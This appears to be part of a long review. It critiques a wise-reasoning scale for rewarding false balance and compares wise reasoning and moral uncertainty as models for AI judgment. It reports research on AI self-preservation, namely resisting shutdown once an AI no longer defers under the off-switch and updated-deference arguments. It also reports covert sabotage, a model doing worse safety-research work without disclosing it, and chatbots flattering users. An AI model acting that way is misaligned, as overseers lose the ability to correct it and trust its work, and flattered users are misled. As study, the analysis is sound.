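Suppose a man hits his wife and says that she provokes him. Trying to understand how he thinks may help her predict when he will be dangerous. But doubting her own view of events may harm her, especially if he keeps telling her that she exaggerates. Looking for a compromise makes no sense, because it would mean accepting some violence.

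Brienza and colleagues classified behaviour in a way that fits this case badly. They counted retaliating, disengaging, and looking for an ally against the other person as antisocial responses to a conflict. For the wife, disengaging could mean moving out, and an ally could be the sister who lends her a bedroom. Higher SWIS scores went with slightly less disengaging and had no link with looking for an ally (.01). Participants with higher scores also looked for impartial advice more often, which could help a victim if the adviser recognised the danger.

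Their measure of balanced blame has a similar problem. Participants rated their own and the other person's responsibility for the conflict from 1 to 5. As with goals, the score is the average of the two ratings minus the difference between them. If the wife rates her own responsibility 1 and her husband's 5, her score is 3 − 4 = −1. If she rates both 3, her score is 3 − 0 = 3, so she scores higher for accepting half the blame for being hit. This measure is not part of the SWIS, but the researchers treated its link with SWIS scores as evidence that the scale measures wisdom. The link was small. The SWIS explained about 2 per cent of the variation beyond what other wisdom scales explained.

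The SWIS was not designed for abuse, which is usually a recurring problem and so falls outside its instructions. In ordinary quarrels, taking more of the blame is often an improvement, since participants blamed the other person much more than themselves (3.8 against 2.4 on average). But what helps in those quarrels may not help the wife.

In the Baltimore survey by Brienza and colleagues, each extra point on the SWIS was associated with about half a point more warmth towards the police, and nearly as much extra trust, among people who strongly identified with the protesters. Someone can feel warmer towards police officers in general and still demand that those responsible for an injustice face trial. But trust is partly a prediction of how the police will behave, so more trust is an improvement only if the police deserve it, and the survey did not assess whether they did.

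The survey also did not measure whether wiser reasoners still supported the protesters' demands. If they did, they were not showing false balance, however warmly they felt. If they had come to see the demands as only half justified, whether that was false balance would depend on the merits of each demand.

The immigration exercise raises a related worry because it asked people to think of arrangements that would "make all parties happy". Under that standard, anyone who benefits from an injustice can veto ending it. Opening a town's whites-only swimming pool to Black residents three days a week is a compromise that might upset fewer white residents than opening it every day, but it is still unjust. In the later experiment during the pandemic, the researchers instead asked for arrangements that "protect and benefit all people". This is a clear improvement, because a fair rule can protect people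 who are unhappy about it. But people doing the wise-reasoning exercise were still not asked who was right. Only the comparison group had to take a stance and give reasons for it.

### Do the replies rescue the measure?

Defenders of wise reasoning can correctly reply that considering a view is not the same as conceding it, so wise reasoning as an ideal does not require false balance. This reply also applies to many SWIS items, which ask only whether people looked for information or checked an opinion. It does not apply to the items about accommodating both people and resolving the situation, on which people score higher for pursuing a settlement. It also does not show that high scorers correctly weigh the two sides they consider.

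Another reply is that people with higher SWIS scores tended to balance self-protection and cooperation more, but the research didn't test when people protect themselves. In the imaginary fishing game, participants made one choice without knowing whether the other players were honest, and the researchers counted only the sustainable catch as cooperative. The game therefore can't show whether wise reasoners stop cooperating with someone who cheats. In the conflicts that people recalled, high scorers had more balanced goals because they put more weight on adjusting to the other person. Their lower rate of disengaging is better evidence for the measure, but it counts only against the charge that wise reasoning is conflict avoidance.

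A deeper reply is that wisdom has to be morally grounded. *Wisdom in the digital age* notes that the common wisdom model requires moral aspirations as well as thinking skills. Glück compares the model to Sternberg's theory, in which wisdom is a "morally-grounded ability to balance different interests". On this account, someone who proposes a halfway compromise between an abuser and a victim is not wise, because they lack the moral aspirations that wisdom requires. According to *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a practically wise person has to notice the ethically relevant features of a situation, think of several possible responses and carry out the morally best one. In the abuse case, a wise person would notice that one person is hitting the other.

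But this reply defends only the ideal of wise reasoning, because the SWIS has no items about moral aims or about noticing that somebody is being wronged. Even as part of the ideal, moral grounding doesn't always settle which side to take, since both the abolitionists and the moderates who wanted to preserve the Union could sincerely claim to care about the common good.

The researchers acknowledge that wise reasoning may sometimes be a mistake. In 2018, Brienza and colleagues wrote that their scale could help identify conditions in which wise reasoning is maladaptive, citing research by McNulty, who also studied the costs of forgiveness. In 2021, they gave immediate physical danger as a possible example. They also asked whether negative feelings towards an outgroup are sometimes wise, and whether polarization is sometimes useful, since it may produce more diverse opinions.

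This is candid, but it concedes much of the objection. If "wise reasoning" can be unwise, the term refers to a set of strategies that usually help, and wisdom also includes knowing when to use them. The 2018 paper quotes Sternberg's similar view that processing information is neither wise nor unwise in itself, and that its wisdom depends on how well the solution fits the context, which a SWIS score does not measure.

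The philosopher Jason Swartwood makes a more general argument for this conclusion in *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020). He argues that researchers can validate a measure of expertise only if they have a clear standard of success. Chess has one, because players win or lose. Researchers needed that standard to find out that choosing the best move in a given position is a good test of expertise, and a better one than remembering positions.

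Teaching is a closer comparison, because good teaching depends heavily on context. Swartwood describes a large project in which trained raters watched videos of lessons and scored teachers on good practices, such as giving useful feedback. These scores did not significantly predict how much students learned. A critical remark may be just what one student needs but badly discourage another, so the number of critical remarks is a poor measure of a teacher's skill. Offers of compromise seem to depend on context in the same way, since they help with Tom and do harm with the builder, but the SWIS scores them the same in both cases.

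Swartwood concludes that current scales may measure some prerequisites of practical wisdom but not wisdom itself, and suggests that researchers stop expecting to measure it. That seems too pessimistic for the narrower question of false balance, because in some conflicts it is clear enough which side is in the wrong, and those conflicts can provide the missing standard of success.

### A study that would decide the question

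Published research on wise reasoning seems never to have systematically varied whether one side was right. A study could do this as follows:

1. Write 24 pairs of conflicts about facts, mistreatment in relationships, and unfair rules. The two versions of each pair have the same people, length and tone, but in one version an added fact puts one side clearly in the wrong. For example, Anna and Tom disagree about how to spend their mother's savings. In the balanced version, both are paying towards her care. In the one-sided version, Tom has secretly been moving her savings into his own account.
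2. Settle the right answers in advance. For factual disputes, use the evidence. For moral ones, keep only the pairs where at least 90 per cent of a politically mixed panel agrees about both versions.
3. Several weeks earlier, have participants fill in the SWIS about six conflicts of their own, which should give a reasonably reliable average.
4. Show each participant 12 one-sided and 12 balanced conflicts, but never both versions of the same pair. In half the one-sided conflicts, put someone from the participant's own group in the wrong.
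5. Ask participants whether one side has a clearly stronger case, and if so which. Then ask them to recommend avoiding, yielding, compromising, contending, integrating or leaving.

The main score would be

discernment = share of one-sided conflicts judged correctly − share of balanced conflicts judged one-sided

Three invented participants show why the study needs both kinds of conflict:

| Participant | One-sided conflicts judged correctly | Balanced conflicts judged one-sided | Discernment |
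|---|---|---|---|
| Sees two equal sides everywhere | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Sees a villain everywhere | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Can tell the difference | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

The first participant would look as wise as the third in a study with only balanced conflicts, and so would the second in a study with only one-sided conflicts. Most existing research resembles the study with only balanced conflicts, because it gives people higher scores for seeing both sides and doesn't test whether they can recognise a dispute in which one side is wrong.

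The measure would capture some real judgment if people with higher SWIS scores showed more discernment, but the false-balance objection would be right if they were simply less likely to call any conflict one-sided. The components might also differ. Perspective-taking and humility could improve discernment, while higher scores on the compromise items could go with missing clear wrongs. Researchers could then reword those items to ask whether people had worked out if a compromise would be fair.

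The study would need about 350 people to detect a correlation of .15 between SWIS scores and discernment with 80 per cent power. A larger version could test cause and effect by randomly assigning participants to the pandemic wise-reasoning exercise, to stating a position with reasons, or to the exercise followed by the question "Whose claim is stronger, and why?" It would need about 390 people in each group to detect a small difference. If the added question improved discernment, it would be a simple remedy for false balance.

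The study could only use conflicts that most people now agree about. A panel of white Americans in 1850 might well have judged slavery a balanced dispute, or disagreed so much that the researchers dropped it. People who can recognise a wrong that nearly everyone condemns may still miss one that most people around them accept.

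## Wise reasoning and moral uncertainty as models of AI judgment

People who realise that their society may be wrong about morality can spread their belief over several moral views instead of trusting one. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*, and some researchers have proposed that AI systems make decisions this way. Johnson and colleagues want machines to use the strategies of wise people.

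Suppose Anna's mother has an AI assistant that monitors a fall sensor. It has recorded three small falls that she hasn't mentioned to her children, and it could send the log to Anna. On a welfare view, sending the log is good because Anna could make the house safer. On an autonomy view, sending it is good if her mother would agree and seriously wrong if she would not.

### Turning moral doubt into a decision

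A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An assistant's credences are *calibrated* if they match how often its beliefs turn out to be true, so that about 70 per cent of the claims it believes with a credence of 0.7 are true. Calibration is not enough for good judgment. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

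Researchers can check whether an assistant is calibrated about facts, such as whether people like Anna's mother usually agree to share a log, but they can't check its credences in moral views the same way, because no later event shows whether the autonomy view was correct. So "well-calibrated" moral credences can only mean credences that reflect the strength of the arguments and leave out no serious view.

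MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule for acting on such credences, which they call *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. An act's choiceworthiness on a moral view is the strength of the reasons that the view gives for choosing it. The rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

expected choiceworthiness = sum over all views of (credence in the view × the act's choiceworthiness on that view)

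One alternative, following whichever view seems most likely, ignores how much is at stake on the other views. Its recommendation can also depend on how finely the views are divided. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival view. If they then distinguish two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and give each 0.3, the rival becomes the most likely view, although nothing relevant to the decision has changed.

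MacAskill and colleagues defend their rule mainly by arguing that people already handle other kinds of uncertainty this way, even uncertainty about necessary truths. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

Another approach is the *moral parliament*, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) favour a voting system in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A minority with 40 per cent of the delegates then keeps some power, and the majority has a reason to make deals with it.

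Researchers have applied ideas about moral uncertainty to machines. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) cites Bogosian's argument that a machine built on one moral theory would probably be wrong, given how much people disagree about morality. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) replaces the single reward that normally guides a learning agent with separate scores from several moral theories, which the agent combines into a compromise policy.

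### Should the assistant send the log?

Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.6 in the welfare view and 0.4 in the autonomy view. As a compromise, it could avoid mentioning the falls but suggest that Anna ring her mother today.

| Option | Welfare view (0.6) | Autonomy view (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the log | +10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
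| Suggest a call | +2 | +2 | 2 |

The assistant should suggest a call, even though the more likely view favours sending the log.

The −20 includes uncertainty about a fact, which is whether Anna's mother would agree or refuse. The assistant thinks the two are equally likely. On the autonomy view, sending the log is worth +10 if she would agree and −50 if she would refuse, which averages −20.

Now suppose the assistant can ask her first, at a cost of 1 for the interruption. If she agrees, sending the log is worth 10 on both views. If she refuses, sending it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = −14, so the assistant should suggest a call instead, which is worth 2. The expected value of asking is therefore

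0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 5

This is 3 points better than suggesting a call straight away. Asking would be worthwhile at any cost below 4.

MacAskill and colleagues value information the same way, including information about morality itself. In one of their examples, a foundation has $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or better conditions for hens. Its leader has only a 1 per cent credence in the view that better conditions for hens have any moral value, but if that view is right, spending the money on hens would do 38 times as much good as spending it on nets. She should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to find out whether the view is right.

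Learning which moral view is correct would be worth 4.8 points to the assistant before costs, slightly more than the 4 points for learning whether Anna's mother agrees. But nobody can tell the assistant which view is correct, whereas she can answer its question in ten seconds.

A complete model of moral uncertainty therefore ranks asking first, but only if asking is among its options. MacAskill and colleagues set out to rank a given set of options, not to find new ones. With only the three options in the table, the assistant suggests a call and never learns that Anna's mother would have been happy to share the log. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, warns of a more extreme version of this problem, in which an agent with the simplest kind of uncertainty about its goals "sums over all this uncertainty and plunges straight ahead on the maximizing action".

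The answer also depends on how the two moral views' scores compare. If the assistant divided all the autonomy view's scores by four, sending the log would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4 and suggesting a call only 1.4, so it would send the log if it could not ask. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such comparisons are often meaningful but acknowledge that more than one can be reasonable. For example, someone who comes to believe that animals matter as much as people could either raise the value of animals or lower the value of people. That choice can determine whether they should eat chicken under the rule.

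### The wise-machines proposal

Johnson and colleagues are interested in problems that are hard to put into such a table. They call a problem *intractable* if analytic methods such as optimisation can't solve it. Their preprint lists seven kinds, all of which could arise when a family is choosing a care home:

| Kind of problem | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Incommensurable | Safety and independence have no common scale |
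| Transformative | Living in a home may change what the mother wants |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list everything that might happen or give it a probability |
| Chaotic | A small stumble could change the next five years |
| Non-stationary | Her memory is getting worse, so last year is a poor guide |
| Out of distribution | Neither child has faced anything like this before |
| Computationally explosive | There are too many combinations of homes, carers and loans to compare |

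In their account, people deal with such problems using two kinds of strategy. *Object-level strategies* produce possible answers. They include rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst case", stories about how events might unfold, and formal calculations. *Metacognitive strategies*, such as intellectual humility and perspective-taking, manage the object-level ones by finding the information they need, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking that the result makes sense.

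Johnson and colleagues give the example of an expert cardiologist who realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether the patient's unusual situation limits what the colleague can tell her, and then adopts his view. They argue that current AI systems are weaker at managing their reasoning in this way than at producing answers.

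Johnson and colleagues propose making AI systems safe by giving them sound strategies rather than the "right" values. People disagree about values, and today's values may be wrong, so building them into powerful machines could hold back moral progress. They also want institutions to channel the behaviour of AI systems, as governments and markets channel people's behaviour.

In the published article, Johnson and colleagues suggest that wise social interaction may be needed "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment". In an earlier abstract, reproduced in *Linkpost to a Summary of "Imagining and building wise machines"*, they more boldly called wise AI an alternative to aligning systems with specific human values. The article is an opinion piece, and they did not build or test such a system.

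### Does the argument work?

The case for wise reasoning over moral uncertainty alone can be put as five claims:

1. Many important decisions are intractable.
2. Moral credences and a rule for combining them don't tell a system what to find out, whom to consult or whether it is asking the right question.
3. Wise strategies help with these tasks.
4. Developers can teach machines these strategies and check that they have learned them.
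5. Machines that use these strategies will be safer, even if nobody has specified the right values.

The first claim is plausible, and the second is mostly right. The assistant could consult Anna's mother, her mother's doctor or Tom. A programmer could add a row to the table for each of these options, but someone has to think of them and estimate how useful each answer would be. The table may also frame the problem badly. If the mother's falls began the week she started new tablets, the urgent question is whether to ring the doctor, not whether to tell Anna, and dividing credence more carefully between welfare and autonomy would not reveal this.

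Wise strategies help with this, but less than their names suggest. "Seek other perspectives" doesn't specify whose perspective matters, so a system could follow it by asking Tom, who knows nothing about the falls. The system still needs to know a good deal about medicine and families, but the strategy prompts it to look for missing people and facts before calculating.

The fourth claim is the weakest. Researchers can compare an assistant's factual predictions with what happened, but Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that wise strategies are much harder to measure. They suggest giving AI systems detailed social dilemmas, like those used in research on people, and having human raters or other AI models score the reasoning. This approach could have the same problems as the measures used on people, including giving credit for balance when one side is clearly right.

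A system can also learn to sound humble. It can write "I may be wrong, and your mother may see this differently" even if the possibility of error doesn't affect what it does next. Johnson and colleagues recognise that a judge may approve an output for the wrong reasons, and suggest rewarding a system only when both its strategy and its answer are right. That would help, but they also cite evidence that models' explanations don't always match the reasoning that produced their answers. A better check is to change the facts and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a humble assistant should ask Anna's mother what she wants if her wishes are unclear, but not if she has already answered.

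The fifth claim has three problems. First, strategies presuppose values. An assistant that balances interests has to decide whose interests count and how much. If a fraudster calls Anna's mother, for example, the assistant should not look for an arrangement that partly satisfies him. A strategy is "sound" only relative to some idea of a good result, so the proposal reduces the need to specify values but does not remove it.

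Another problem is that doing nothing can cause harm. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a wise system might have a bias towards inaction, not acting when an action risks harm according to one of several human norms. This is sensible when the assistant is deciding whether to share private records. But if Anna's mother is unconscious on the kitchen floor, calling an ambulance without her permission might break a norm of consent, and waiting could kill her. Johnson and colleagues say that the bias needs metacognitive regulation, but the system can do this well only if it recognises that her death would be much worse than an unwanted ambulance.

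There may also be no option that is safe on every moral view, and an AI system that avoided everything any view condemned could hardly do anything. Some philosophers have argued that people who are unsure about the ethics of eating meat should avoid it, because no view forbids being vegetarian. MacAskill and colleagues reply that on some views, buying meat from well-treated animals is good because it leads to the creation of more animals with happy lives.

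The last problem is that what is true of people may not be true of machines. Johnson and colleagues point out that people with wise metacognition tend to be more oriented towards the common good, and suggest that wise AI might be too. Their evidence includes public goods experiments by Grossmann and colleagues, which give only mixed support for the link even in people. People who reason wisely also usually have friends, reputations and a capacity for guilt, any of which could explain why they cooperate. A machine could learn the same reasoning strategies without having any of these. Johnson and colleagues also say that AI wisdom might differ sharply from human wisdom, because much of human metacognition exists to save scarce mental effort.

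They reply that trying to build wise AI is still better than making systems more capable but no wiser, and that AI will remain a collaborative tool "at least in the medium term". The first point is reasonable, but the second is already doubtful, since companies use AI agents that can make some decisions on their own, such as whether to refund a customer.

### Why an uncertain machine might accept correction

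One safety advantage of moral uncertainty, which can be shown mathematically, is that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them correct it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how good an action would be for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can approve the action or switch the robot off. Let *U* be the action's value to her, with being switched off worth 0. If she always approves good actions and stops bad ones, the robot's gain from waiting is the smaller of two quantities:

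gain = min{P(*U* > 0) × average *U* when positive, P(*U* < 0) × average size of *U* when negative}

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Asking Anna's mother about the log is worthwhile for the same reason.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example in which an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. In one version, Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, and in another, anywhere from −10 to 90.

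| Rob's estimate | Book at once | Ask Alice first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 | 0.5 |

In the second version, Rob is already 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, so asking gains very little. If asking meant losing even 1 point, he should book without asking.

Small errors in communication matter too. Suppose Rob sometimes mishears yes as no, or no as yes, and always follows the answer he hears. In the first version, asking is still better unless he mishears more than about 31 per cent of the time. In the second, booking at once becomes the better choice when he mishears just over 1 per cent of the time.

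An AI system also has less reason to let a person switch it off when that person is prone to mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. A very confident AI system could judge an adult who disagrees with it to be much like the toddler.

Neth identifies further conditions for the argument to hold. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. The guarantee also requires the machine to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, which is unrealistic because perfect updating can require too much computation.

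Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a more favourable conclusion about uncertainty. They prove that if people make mistakes because of their limited mental abilities, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want, rather than relying on a single best guess. However, representing this uncertainty does not guarantee supervision.

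Benavoli and colleagues also identify a problem with a common way of training language models, in which people have to say which of two answers is better. Someone who finds the answers incomparable may choose one today and the other tomorrow. The system then treats her as unreliable, which weakens its reason to defer to her. They therefore want systems to allow for incomplete preferences. This fits Johnson and colleagues' point that some values have no common scale.

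The deference argument is weakest for the systems people worry about most. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable AI could learn what it can from watching people and then have no reason to defer to them. The AI might also foresee this and resist shutdown now, so that it could act on what it learns later. If its method of learning values was flawed, it would be confidently wrong and hard to correct.

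*Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment* disputes how damaging this objection is. But one contributor to the discussion points out that developers would still need a learning method that reaches the right answer once it has all the evidence. Many researchers want machines to accept correction because they doubt that anyone can design such a method.

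Designers can't solve this problem just by making the machine less confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too little confidence is less useful, and that it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. But a robot calibrated this way has less reason to defer as the evidence grows.

Wise reasoning has the same limit. Johnson and colleagues include in it "epistemic deference", a willingness to defer to others' expertise. The cardiologist defers because her colleague knows something she doesn't. A machine that knew more than its users about everything relevant would have no such reason to defer to them. Intellectual humility would help only if the machine could doubt its own way of learning even after considering all the evidence, and nobody seems to know how to reliably build in that doubt.

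Benavoli and colleagues propose a different safeguard: giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, so that no benefit from finishing a task could outweigh them. This does not depend on the machine being unsure, so it would also apply to a confident machine. Developers would still have to train a system that really has this priority.

### Rivals or parts of one system?

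Moral uncertainty and wise reasoning mostly serve different purposes. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, maximising expected choiceworthiness is an object-level strategy, a formal calculation that produces an answer. A reasoner would use wise metacognition to judge whether the calculation suits the problem, which options and people it has left out, and whether to trust the result.

*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026) uses 450 written dilemmas to train a system that divides its moral judgment among consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. This can show that a case is contested, but a division of 50, 30 and 20 per cent does not determine what to do. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) links uncertainty to action. Under its rules, a system gives a full answer with a disclaimer when uncertainty is low, a partial answer and a reference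 to an authority when it is moderate, and a warning when it is high. But these rules depend only on how uncertain the system is, while the right response also depends on what is at stake and whether anyone can supply the missing fact.

Wise reasoning also needs the calculation, which estimates the value of an answer to show when asking is worth the delay. An assistant told only to be humble and consult others could ask Anna's mother about everything, including whether to call an ambulance while she is unconscious.

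The two models compete if wise reasoning strategies are meant to replace any commitment about values. The uncertainty model is more transparent about values because its credences and scores are written down, so people can challenge them. An assistant that "balances viewpoints" makes similar judgments without stating them. The most promising design would use wise reasoning strategies to find the options and the missing facts, and calibrated uncertainty to compare the options. It would obey instructions to stop, regardless of what the comparison recommended.

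## How AI systems reason and advise about conflict

Suppose Anna tells a chatbot about her quarrel with her brother, Tom. It might write a reply that considers Tom's worries, acknowledges uncertainty and suggests a trial period. If it can also act for her, for example by searching their mother's medical records, it might find conflicting information and never mention it. Even an excellent reply might not make Anna more willing to ring Tom.

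Researchers therefore need separate evidence on whether a model shows the components of wise reasoning in its text, whether it shows them in its conduct, and whether people handle conflicts better after using it. Text is the easiest of the three to study but provides the least evidence about judgment.

### Giving the "Dear Abby" test to a chatbot

The interview method that Grossmann's group uses with people needs few changes for language models. Researchers can ask a model the same questions about a letter, and raters can score the answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

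To compare models fairly with people, researchers should use new letters, because a model's training data may include the columnist's published reply. Models and people should write answers of similar length, since longer answers tend to score higher. Researchers should also ask a model each question many times, because its answers vary. The SWIS can't be used with chatbots, because it asks about a recent quarrel of one's own, which a chatbot doesn't have.

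Only one direct test seems to have been published, and it is informal and already old. In *Dear AI* (2024), the science writer David Robson described how Grossmann gave GPT-4 and Claude Opus prompts based on "Dear Abby" letters, and three research assistants scored the answers. One letter came from a newly married woman whose husband insists that she go to bed when he does. GPT-4's reply scored 2 out of 3 each for recognising change, seeking compromise and predicting how the conflict might end, but 0 for both intellectual humility and considering different perspectives. According to Robson, this pattern was fairly typical of both models.

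The zeros are easy to understand, because GPT-4 had read only the wife's letter, yet it wrote of the husband that "his controlling behaviour is not healthy". That may be true, but a wise adviser would want to know why bedtime matters so much to him. Grossmann's impression was that the models did better than people on several components but not on humility. But he called the analysis "quick and dirty", and the team did not test people on exactly the same prompts. Both models are also several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

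Larger tests are now practical because models can help with the scoring. In *Shadows of wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had GPT-4 and other models score 347 adults' accounts of a workplace conflict for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and a search for compromise, and compared the results with expert coders' judgments. But a model that scores other models may share their weaknesses, such as giving credit for a familiar phrase.

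*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) examined answers to everyday moral questions by four newer models, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. All four expressed uncertainty frequently in over half of their answers. They also inferred other people's feelings, in lines such as "They didn't mean to hurt or disappoint you". A rater might credit that line as perspective-taking, but one side of a story isn't enough to establish whether it is true. Counting words like "might" would therefore miss the most important kind of humility, which is noticing that the other person hasn't given their side.

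Models do very well on tests with an agreed answer. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), gave five such tests to six models, including DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two versions of ChatGPT. The models averaged 81 per cent, and the people in the original validation studies averaged 56 per cent. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked model-written advice above the most popular human advice on Reddit. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a more capable model does not necessarily give better advice.

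These results, which concern wise-sounding language, show that models can recognise and write good advice. A model may still behave differently from how it advises others to, as Glück admits she does in family quarrels.

### When an agent finds conflicting evidence

A better test of humility is what a system does when it has reason to doubt itself. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested this in *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) with AI agents, which can search the web and run programs over many steps. The five set-ups were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5, Qwen-Agent with two sizes of Qwen3.5, and Nemotron-ToolOrchestra.

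In one set of tasks, the researchers first asked each model a factual question to find out what it believed. They then gave the agent the question with two passages that contradicted each other. A matched version had two passages that agreed. In another set, contradictions could arise by themselves during long research tasks. The researchers scored three kinds of behaviour:

- *Identify*: the agent notices the conflict while it works.
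- *Solve*: it then takes a new step to settle the matter, such as another search.
- *Escalate*: if its final answer is wrong, the answer at least admits uncertainty.

The last measure is

escalation rate = wrong answers that admit uncertainty / all wrong answers

Here are two invented agents that each complete 100 tasks with conflicting evidence:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 50 |
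| Wrong answers that admit uncertainty | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that sound certain | 18 | 10 |
| Escalation rate | 10% | 80% |

Agent A is more accurate, but it also misleads its user more often. Sun and colleagues found the same fault in some of the more accurate real agents, which noticed a conflict while working but did not mention any remaining doubt in their wrong final answers. The agents mentioned the conflicting answers most often in the first tenth of their work, and several did little to follow them up. Changing the agents' standing instructions often made them admit uncertainty more, but it also lowered their accuracy.

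The matched tasks are the study's main strength, because an agent that expresses doubt about everything loses points on the first measure. But the escalation rate counts only wrong answers, so an agent that ended every reply with "I may be mistaken" would get a perfect score.

These results are more direct evidence of judgment than advice letters are, because the agents had to act on their doubts. But they cover only one component of wise reasoning, and only disputes about facts, so an agent that reports two contradictory pharmacy records to Anna may still be bad at understanding Tom.

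Ethical doubt does not guarantee openness. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that a model's ethical doubts were associated with it doing worse work without disclosing this.

Compromise can also look different in conduct. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared the choices that members of a pair made alone with those they made together. Each pair had a bolder and a more cautious member. The table shows how far each moved towards the other, on the study's own scale:

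| | Bolder member | More cautious member |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B agents with assigned personas | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The more cautious member conceded more among the agents, whereas the bolder member did among people. Neither pattern is always wiser, since caution can be excessive. But if agents like these decided how much risk Anna's mother should take at home, the more worried of her children might lose influence over the decision without noticing.

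### Chatbots that take the user's side

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

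The team then ran three experiments on what such replies do to people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it in eight exchanges with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on scales from 1 to 7:

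| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Repair meant actions such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The flattery's effect on real quarrels was much smaller than on imagined ones, but still clear (95 per cent confidence interval −0.75 to −0.22). Neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label made the flattery significantly less effective.

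As a possible explanation, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the article that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often. If Anna's chatbot discusses only Anna, she may more easily forget that Tom has a side. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, which gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots sycophantic.

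This is some of the best evidence on how AI affects people in conflicts, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots and used real quarrels. Its two main limits are that the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised, and that they compared flattering replies with non-flattering ones rather than with no advice. In the imagined quarrels, the non-flattering reply said the participant was wrong, so part of the gap may be because criticism made people more apologetic. Apologising is also not always wise, since someone whose partner hits them may need a chatbot that says they are right.

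A later project suggests that the effects of sycophancy depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared one with a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict once, those with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less. The two teams share members, including Cheng, so the later team is unlikely to have set out to discredit the earlier result. The two projects also measured different outcomes, so flattery might reduce willingness to apologise without changing how people see the other person.

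Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but the two groups' intellectual humility was practically the same (*d* = 0.01).

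Many people may also prefer sycophantic advice to balanced advice. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best.

### Asking people to do the reasoning

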